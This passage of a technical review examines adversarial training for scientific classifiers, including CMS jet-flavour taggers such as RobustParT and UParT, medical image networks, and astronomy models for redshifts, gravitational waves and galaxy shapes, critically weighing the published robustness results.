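
where sᵢ is the standard deviation of input i, calculated from the middle 90% of its values. Both methods keep the size of each slope, which FGSM discards. NGM then stretches each shift by the input's natural spread, and R-NGM drops that factor.

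De Moor dropped it because a steep slope indicates an input on which the prediction depends strongly. R-NGM shifts each input in proportion to its slope, so the attack preserves the relative importance of the inputs. It uses the same formula as the fast gradient L2 method, which researchers had long used on images.

The logistic classifier from the beginning shows the difference. Its clean score was 0.7 and its slopes were in the ratio −2 to 3 to −1. The NGM row assumes that the three features have spreads of 1, 0.5 and 2.

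| Attack with ε = 0.2 | Shifts of the three features | New score |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.200, +0.200, −0.200 | −0.50 |
| NGM | −0.107, +0.080, −0.107 | 0.14 |
| R-NGM | −0.107, +0.160, −0.053 | −0.05 |

FGSM degrades performance the most here because its ε limits the change to each input (an L∞ bound), whereas R-NGM's ε limits the length of the whole change (an L2 bound). For a network with 650 inputs, such as DeepJet, FGSM at ε = 0.01 makes a change of L2 length 0.25. De Moor trained with R-NGM at ε = 0.002, a typical shift of 0.00008 per input across 650 inputs.

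De Moor chose these small budgets because they were the largest that did not reduce accuracy on clean jets. The limit for NGM was 0.01. Half of the training steps used clean jets and the ordinary loss. The rest used perturbed jets and a loss, related to TRADES, that added the cross-entropy on the perturbed jet to the divergence between the predictions for the clean and perturbed versions. Training with multi-step attacks would have taken too long. Nominal training took about a day, and De Moor estimated that training with six-step PGD would take the whole week available.

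On simulated jets, Particle Transformers trained this way matched the nominally trained one on clean inputs and beat it under FGSM, NGM and R-NGM attacks. The network trained with R-NGM was the most robust overall and had the smallest gradients. For inputs describing charged particles, the average gradient length was 0.059 with nominal training, 0.011 with NGM and 0.006 with R-NGM.

Small gradients can indicate either robustness or gradient masking. To distinguish the two, De Moor computed perturbations on the nominal network and applied them to the other two. These transferred attacks did less damage than direct ones, whereas in Kurakin's ImageNet network they had done more, which exposed masking. De Moor concluded that masking was absent, but the evidence does not fully support this, because all the attacks took a single step and networks that mask their gradients have passed similar tests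 and then failed under PGD.

### RobustParT and UParT

CMS adopted these methods in its reconstruction software, which identifies particles and jets from detector signals. The first adversarially trained tagger in this software was RobustParT, a Particle Transformer trained with NGM but without the TRADES-like loss. The thesis *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024) calls this the first time a high-energy particle detector's official software included an adversarially robust algorithm.

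The next model, the Unified Particle Transformer (UParT), also recognises jets from strange quarks and tau leptons (heavy relatives of the electron), and estimates a correction to each jet's momentum. De Moor trained the first version with R-NGM at ε = 0.001, again the largest perturbation limit that left performance on unperturbed data unchanged.

CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) introduces a second version, UParT v2. It has 5.7 million weights, up from 2 million, and was trained on 70 million jets, up from 35 million, with a different optimiser and changes to the network's internal functions. Adversarial training is not among the listed differences, and the accompanying description of the method covers both versions. Seidel (2026), in *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3*, also describes UParT as including adversarial training and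 cites the notes on both versions. The second version therefore almost certainly kept adversarial training, although neither document gives its value of ε.

The table shows the share of bottom jets that each tagger identifies when it mislabels a fixed share of other jets as bottom jets. CMS measured these efficiencies on simulated top-quark pairs. ParticleNet, a network that links each particle to its nearest neighbours, had no adversarial training, and the DeepJet results are for the standard version.

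| Tagger | 10% mistakes | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | 0.936 | 0.828 | 0.667 | 0.485 |
| RobustParT | 0.909 | 0.817 | 0.687 | 0.530 |
| ParticleNet | 0.952 | 0.858 | 0.706 | 0.512 |
| UParT v1 | 0.951 | 0.854 | 0.718 | 0.565 |
| UParT v2 | 0.955 | 0.859 | 0.734 | 0.596 |

The adversarially trained taggers do best at the strictest threshold. At a mistake rate of 0.01%, even RobustParT is ahead of ParticleNet, although it is behind DeepJet at 1% and 10%. These comparisons do not show whether adversarial training caused the gains or the losses, because RobustParT differs from DeepJet in architecture as well as training, and UParT v1 added layers, inputs, tasks and training data to RobustParT. Both versions of UParT apparently used adversarial training, so comparing them does not show its effect either.

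The ranking also depends on the test sample. In De Moor's tests on simulated top-quark pairs, which counted only light jets mistaken for bottom jets as errors, RobustParT identified 86.1% of bottom jets at a 1% error rate, compared with 84.4% for DeepJet. Tests on clean simulated jets can show at most that adversarial training does little harm.

### Accuracy and the gap between data and simulation

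A tagger's accuracy may also affect the size of the gap, which complicates comparisons of different taggers on recorded data. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024) estimated uncertainties for several networks that identify jets from fast-moving top quarks, and found that the most accurate networks had the largest uncertainties.

Greif, who worked on the study, reports results at thresholds that kept half of the top-quark jets. ParticleNet accepted one background jet in 156, a simpler network with 15 hand-designed inputs accepted one in 47, and an "energy flow network" accepted one in 24. ParticleNet had the largest uncertainty and the energy flow network the smallest. The energy flow network gives little weight to low-momentum particles, whose pattern depends most on the model used in the simulation. For both ParticleNet and the energy flow network,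 the main source of uncertainty was the difference between Pythia and Herwig. More accurate networks tended to have larger uncertainties, but an image-based network had low accuracy and a large uncertainty.

These uncertainties came from varying the simulation. Only the network with hand-designed inputs had a measured scale factor to compare them with. This factor was below one at every jet momentum, so real top-quark jets passed less often than simulated ones, but the estimated uncertainty was large enough to cover the difference.

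For bottom-jet taggers, the evidence from recorded data is mixed. Greif concludes from an ATLAS comparison that gains in performance have brought larger differences between data and simulation. But *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) reports that data and simulation agree about as well for GN2, a transformer, as for its weaker predecessor DL1d. With thresholds that kept 70% of bottom jets, GN2 improved the rejection of charm jets in recorded data by a factor of 3.5 and of light jets by 1.8. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* gives factors of roughly 3 and 2 in simulation, so most of the improvement carried over to real jets.

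Both accounts can be right if they use different measures of the gap. Rejection is one divided by the mistake rate. If two taggers each make 20% more mistakes on real light jets than on simulated ones, rejection falls from 100 to 83 for one and from 500 to 417 for the other. The drop is five times as large for the second tagger, but the scale factor is 1.2 for both.

### UParT with and without adversarial training

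To separate the effect of adversarial training from that of architecture and data, De Moor trained a nominal UParT under the same conditions as the R-NGM version. The two performed equally well on clean simulated jets. The adversarially trained version did better under NGM and R-NGM attacks, and also when the perturbations came from the nominal network.

De Moor then applied both to data that CMS recorded in 2022, using events with an electron, a muon and jets. These events come mostly from top-quark pairs, so they contain many bottom jets, unlike the Z boson events in the two earlier comparisons. The plots show the bottom-jet score of one jet per event before any scale factors were applied. At low scores, the R-NGM version agreed better with the data than the nominal version did, and slightly better than ParticleNet did. It also agreed better than either of them at high scores, which De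 Moor examined on a stretched scale.

This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training helps on recorded collisions, because the two versions of UParT have the same design and the same clean accuracy. It is still preliminary, since De Moor judged the agreement by eye, for one kind of event and apparently one training run of each version.

The scale factors for RobustParT, however, were not significantly better than those for ParticleNet, which had nominal training. De Moor suggests that the added robustness may have been too small compared with the errors in the simulation. The two models also have different architectures, and RobustParT used an earlier form of adversarial training that De Moor considers suboptimal.

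The small perturbation budgets (ε) could explain the result. De Moor acknowledges that choosing ε to protect clean accuracy may limit robustness, and proposes matching ε to the known errors in important inputs, such as how far a track passes from the collision point. Even a larger budget would not cover errors in the number or kind of particles in a jet.

When De Moor finished the thesis in December 2024, CMS was using UParT but had not yet calibrated it. De Moor expected the calibration to show whether the better agreement leads to better scale factors. To isolate the effect of R-NGM, CMS would also need to calibrate the nominal version on the same events.

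## Studies in medicine, astronomy and other sciences

Medical researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy on real images from a different source because hospitals hold large collections of scans that doctors have already diagnosed. Physicists cannot do this with recorded jets, and astronomers have reliable labels for only some of the objects they photograph. In medicine, the perturbation may represent a deliberate attack, such as insurance fraud, or a scanner fault, while in astronomy it nearly always represents a fault in an instrument or in image processing.

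### Chest X-rays and separate normalisation

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans, and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. They compared standard training, ordinary adversarial training, and adversarial training with separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images, as in AdvProp. The attack was ten-step PGD with ε = 0.005 on pixel values from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the ε usually used for CIFAR-10.

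Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the knee and lung images, and lowered it less on the much larger set of X-rays. With separate normalisation, the AUC did not differ significantly from that of nominal training on any of the three datasets. Among the diseases in the X-rays, pneumonia was an exception. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable at recognising it, and only 2.4% of the images showed it.

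The X-ray test set contained only 202 images, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. Such a test could easily miss a modest loss of accuracy, so it provides limited evidence that the accuracies were equal.

They also tested the networks on 22,433 X-rays from a different institution. Separate normalisation again gave a higher AUC than ordinary adversarial training and came close to nominal training, though it was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. Adversarial training therefore gave no overall advantage on images from another institution, which medical classifiers are likely to be used on in practice.

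Another difficulty is that the network has separate layers for clean and perturbed images, and it is accurate when it uses the first set and robust when it uses the second. A hospital would have to choose a set for each incoming scan without knowing whether someone had altered it. The results do not show that either set makes the network both robust and as accurate as one with nominal training.

The clearest benefit was in the saliency maps, which colour each pixel by the gradient of the loss to show where a small change would most affect the answer. Six radiologists rated maps for 100 images of each kind, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). The table gives the average ratings.

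| Images | Nominal training | Adversarial training | With separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

A further test compared adversarial training with random pixel noise on X-rays. One radiologist's ratings of the maps averaged 1.14 after training with weak noise, 1.35 with strong noise and 2.14 with adversarial examples, so greater variety in the training images does not explain the whole improvement. Even the best maps were far from reliable, since their average fell between 2 (a doubtful correlation with the disease) and 3 (a definite but partial one) on the radiologists' scale. Han and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

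### One pattern for every scan

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. A flawed detector can also leave the same mark on every scan, so in this respect universal perturbations resemble real faults more closely than PGD perturbations do. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such patterns on retinal scans in four classes, chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion.

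The algorithm built each pattern from zero by going through the training images in random order and adding a small FGSM step for each one, while keeping the pattern's total size within a limit. In the main tests, the pattern's L2 norm was at most 4% of an average image's norm, or 6% for retinal scans.

They then retrained each network in five rounds. In each round they computed ten patterns against the current network, added one at random to each image in half of the training set, and trained for five more epochs. They tested each retrained network with a new pattern computed against it, a step that most of the collider studies left out. The table gives fooling ratios on test images.

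| Images | Random pattern, before retraining | Universal perturbation, before retraining | New universal perturbation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 1.0% | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2.4% | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin lesions | 14.1% | 92.2% | 82.1% |

Retraining did not affect accuracy on clean images, but it worked well only for retinal scans. The apparent improvement on chest X-rays is largely misleading. Half of the test X-rays showed pneumonia, so an attack that makes the network classify every image as healthy renders it useless but changes only about half of its classifications, which gives a fooling ratio near 50%. The new pattern had roughly this effect after retraining, when it made the network classify most X-rays as healthy.

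The retinal result also doesn't show how uneven the errors were. Under attack, the retrained network still diagnosed about 40% of healthy retinas as having diabetic macular oedema, a swelling caused by leaking blood vessels. Healthy retinas made up a quarter of the test set, so this error accounts for about 10 of the 13.1 percentage points.

Retraining worked better against targeted patterns, which push every image towards one chosen diagnosis. For retinal scans and X-rays, their success rate fell from about 95% to the level expected without an attack. For skin lesions, it fell to about 30%, still three times that level.

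An actual scanner fault would probably do less harm than these patterns. Random patterns of the same size had much less effect, and patterns computed for one network design changed about 2% of other designs' answers on retinal scans, 10% on X-rays and 45% on skin lesions. A scanner fault, like an error in a collider simulation, does not depend on the network's weights, so its effect should be closer to that of a random pattern or one computed for a different network design.

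### Training on realistic image faults

Researchers who know which faults to expect can simulate them in the training data. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with adversarial training on chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels. The five faults they used were random noise, altered contrast, blur, rotation and tilt. For each fault, they trained ten network designs, varying the share of training images altered but keeping the total number the same.

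Altering 20% of the training images had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy, and the resulting networks made about as many errors on altered test images as on clean ones. Networks trained normally did much worse on rotated, tilted or blurred images. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255 did not help with these three alterations, but it reduced errors on noisy images and on images with altered contrast.

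On photographs, too, adversarial training helped most with changes similar to the perturbations used in training. Rotating an image by 60 degrees moves its contents to different pixels and can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the training included nothing similar.

The comparison favours training on simulated faults, because each network trained that way was tested on the same fault. How well these networks would cope with an unanticipated fault remains untested here, but the results show that adversarial training is a poor substitute for simulating a known one. Training on a mixture of faults also worked when several occurred together. Chuah and colleagues altered half of the training images, a tenth with each fault, then gave every test image a 50% chance of having each fault. The error rate was 9.9 percentage points lower than with nominal training on the X-rays and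 5.2 points lower on breast ultrasound images.

### Network size and pathology slides

Medical datasets are often small and have few classes, which may change how large a network should be. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness for medical images*, found that small networks resisted attack better after nominal training. On chest X-rays, under PGD at ε = 1, a five-layer network was 88.4% accurate, compared with 15.1% for a ResNet-8 and 0.8% for a ResNet-50. All three were about 97% accurate on clean images. They recommend that medical teams without the expertise to defend a network choose the smallest one that performs adequately. That advice needs further testing, because both of their attacks relied on gradients, and masked gradients could also explain the five-layer network's high accuracy under attack.

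Adversarial training made both ResNets more robust. On chest X-rays at ε = 10, ten times the earlier budget, the ResNet-8 was 82.1% accurate under PGD attack and the ResNet-50 was 61.1% accurate. Clean accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.0% for the ResNet-8 and from 96.9% to 89.9% for the ResNet-50. On retinal scans, however, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was both more accurate and more robust than the ResNet-8. These results therefore do not support a general rule about whether smaller or larger networks do better with adversarial training.

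A pathology slide is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into patches, and all the patches from one patient share a diagnosis. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2025) used this structure to train a network on brain-tumour slides from 303 patients. The network learned to give similar internal representations to patches from the same slide or patient, while a five-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 perturbed the patches to push those representations apart. A simple classifier then assigned each test patch to a class by comparing it with the most similar training patches.

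| Training | Clean accuracy, patches | Under PGD, patches | Clean accuracy, patients | Under PGD, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 83.1% | 5.5% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial, patches only | 44.8% | 44.2% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Adversarial, with slides and patients | 66.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

Adversarial training on patches alone lowered clean accuracy, and using slides and patients recovered more than half of that loss. The remaining loss of 17 percentage points on patches is large for a medical tool. The accuracy under attack is also probably too high, because the test attack tried to make a patch's representation differ from its original, which does not necessarily move it towards another class. In a few cases, accuracy was higher under attack than on clean images. An attack that directly targeted the final classification would be a stricter test. The test set also had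 only 60 patients, so each one accounts for 1.7 percentage points of patient-level accuracy.

### Galaxy distances and gravitational waves

Astronomers estimate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light as the universe expands. Measuring redshift precisely requires a spectrum, which takes a lot of telescope time to record, so for most galaxies they estimate it from images taken through a few colour filters. In *Adversarial training applied to Convolutional Neural Network for photometric redshift predictions*, Campagne (2020) trained networks to do this on 100,000 real images from a sky survey, with redshifts measured from spectra as the labels. An estimate counted as an outlier if its error, divided by one plus the true redshift, exceeded 0.05.

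Random noise of up to 0.01 per pixel had no effect on the nominally trained network, but adversarial perturbations of the same size were very damaging.

| Training | Outliers, clean | Outliers, FGSM | Outliers, ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1% | 42% | 59% |
| 20% FGSM examples | 1% | 1% | No improvement |
| 50% PGD examples, larger network | 2% | 6% | 6% |

The second row matches early results on photographs. After FGSM training, the typical error was lower on perturbed images (0.008) than on clean ones (0.011), which suggests label leaking and is consistent with the failure against PGD.

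Training on PGD examples did not help the original network either. It worked only after Campagne widened the last convolutional stage, so that the final layers received 38,657 features instead of 22,273. Adding parameters elsewhere made no difference. The larger network's typical error on clean images rose from 0.011 to 0.015, and its average error, or bias, went from 0.00003 to −0.0021. Random errors largely cancel when astronomers combine many galaxies, but a bias remains. For a large survey, this loss of accuracy could matter more than protection from a perturbation that may never occur.

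Campagne argues that one cannot entirely rule out adversarial perturbations, because images pass through many processing steps before they reach the network. But a processing error would have to line up closely with the network's gradient to do comparable damage.

*Adaptive Epsilon Adversarial Training for Robust Gravitational Wave Parameter Estimation* (Yang, Zhu and Zhang, 2024) illustrates the risk of relying on one-step attacks. Yang, Zhu and Zhang trained a network to estimate the masses and distances of merging black holes from simulated gravitational waves, the ripples in space produced by events such as these mergers. The network produces a probability distribution, and its loss is the negative log of the density at the true values. They trained it on FGSM examples with a budget between 0.01 and 0.1, using smaller budgets for signals with steeper gradients.

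The loss on clean signals was 4.2, compared with 4.0 for nominal training, and it averaged 5.8 under FGSM attacks across that range of budgets. For PGD at ε = 0.05, the abstract gives 6.4 but the results section gives 25. Relative to clean signals, a loss of 6.4 means that the typical density at the true values falls by a factor of 9, while a loss of 25 means it falls by a factor of about a billion. If the second figure is correct, PGD largely defeats the defence, even though the network still did better than the others in the comparison.

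Gravitational-wave researchers can also check a network's answer against a physical model, a safeguard that image classifiers lack. The model gives the probability of the recorded data for any proposed masses and distances. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) uses it to reweight the network's proposed values. For one adversarial example, the effective share of usable proposals was only 0.006%, which exposed the network's failure. The paper's main network was also unusually hard to attack, even without adversarial training. The paper attributes this to very noisy training data and to a first layer that initially passes on only patterns resembling real signals.

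Adversarial training is also unsuitable for finding failures on inputs far from the training data. For this reason, *Towards a robust and reliable deep learning approach* (2023), a study of gravitational-wave detection, used a generative adversarial network to search for such failures instead.

### Domain adaptation for galaxy shapes

In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) used an adversarial attack to test networks but did not train on adversarial examples. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort simulated galaxies into spirals, ellipticals and mergers. Each galaxy appeared in two versions, a noisier one that imitated one year of observations by the Rubin Observatory in Chile and one that imitated ten years.

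Their defence was domain adaptation, which encourages a network to represent two datasets in the same way. It needed labels only for the ten-year images. The training loss was

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + 0.05\,\text{MMD}, \qquad \text{MMD} = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

Here a and a′ are the network's internal representations of two ten-year images, b and b′ are those of two one-year images, and a bar denotes an average over pairs. The function k is near 1 for similar representations and near 0 for very different ones. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is therefore close to zero when the two sets of representations overlap. Adversarial training would not have used the one-year images.

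The adversarial test changed a single pixel to imitate a cosmic ray, a dead camera pixel or an error in image compression. A search algorithm tried many pixels and values and kept the changes that most raised the probability of a wrong class.

| Measure | Nominal training | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ten-year images | 72% | 82% |
| Accuracy, one-year images | 43% | 66% |
| Mean distance to one-year version | 20.2 | 29.7 |
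| Mean distance to attacked version | 16.8 | 38.1 |

Domain adaptation helped with the noisier images. Some of the gain may have come from better training in general, since accuracy also rose by 10 points on the ten-year images, which Ćiprijanović and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. A smaller network gained 9 points on the noisier images and lost 1 point on the ten-year images.

The last row of the table, which gives the straight-line distance between a network's internal representations of an original image and its attacked version, is much weaker evidence of robustness. Ćiprijanović and colleagues argue that attacked images had to move 2.3 times as far to reach a wrong class. But each network has its own internal scale, and doubling all of a network's representations would double these distances without making it more robust. The distance to the one-year version also grew, even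 though the network classified those images more accurately. A companion paper, *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy* (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021), reports that the distances to attacked images also became more spread out, with their standard deviation rising from 5.0 to 15.5.

The search for attacks changed the predicted class of 136 out of 150 images for both networks. It needed more attempts after domain adaptation, which indicates some added resistance, but the adapted network was still easy to fool.

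Neither paper compares domain adaptation with the simplest alternative, adding the known noise to labelled ten-year images and training on those too. This would probably work well, because the two versions differ only in exposure time. Domain adaptation is more useful when researchers have unlabelled images from a new instrument but cannot simulate how it differs from the old one.

Astronomers sometimes use "adversarial training" to mean domain-adversarial training. For example, *Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series* (2025) uses the term for a method that makes simulated data from two telescopes harder to tell apart.

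### Perturbations modelled on real errors

*Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics* (2022) examined whether adversarial perturbations resemble errors that really occur, using a network that estimates properties of the universe from maps of matter density. Realistic errors were closer to the adversarial attacks than to unperturbed data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper recommends adding adversarial examples to training, but it provides evidence only that one network design is vulnerable, not that retraining it helps.

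The resemblance is poorer for heart traces (ECGs). *CPR* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the rapid jitter PGD adds to a trace is easy to detect, whereas smooth perturbations can imitate natural variations in a heartbeat. Training on ordinary PGD examples may therefore prepare a network for the wrong kind of change. Network design can also help with common recording faults. *TRACE* (2026) describes an ECG network trained without adversarial examples or augmentation that imitated these faults. On all three datasets tested, it outperformed the other networks trained the same way when the traces contained random noise or lacked two of the twelve leads.

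An attack can also be limited to changes that occur in practice. *Large-scale cervical precancerous screening via AI-assisted cytology whole slide image analysis* (2024) perturbs only the colour of a slide, using three numbers that apply to the whole image. Slides do differ in colour, but with only three values to change, an adversarial search has less advantage over random perturbation. For a linear score with equal weights, the adversarial change moves the score only 1.7 times as far as a typical random one, compared with 28 times for the pixels of a handwritten digit. Random colour changes could therefore work almost as well and would take less computation.

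In remote sensing, a hyperspectral image records a detailed spectrum for every pixel, which helps to distinguish materials or crops. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found that adversarial training made several network designs more robust on such images. Networks trained with the standard method also resisted 50-step PGD and AutoAttack better than those trained with a variant designed for remote sensing. But robustness improved much more for some classes than for others, so a network with good average robustness could still misclassify a particular type of land cover under attack.

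Perturbing a molecule may change its true properties, in which case training a network to keep its original answer would teach it something false. The network usually receives a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links. The FLAG method, described in *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025), uses gradients to shift the numbers that represent each atom and leaves the bonds unchanged. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) also tests attacks on the bonds, comparing its method with five others on seven sets of molecules. A slightly shifted atom may not correspond to any real element, and a molecule with a different bond is a different substance.
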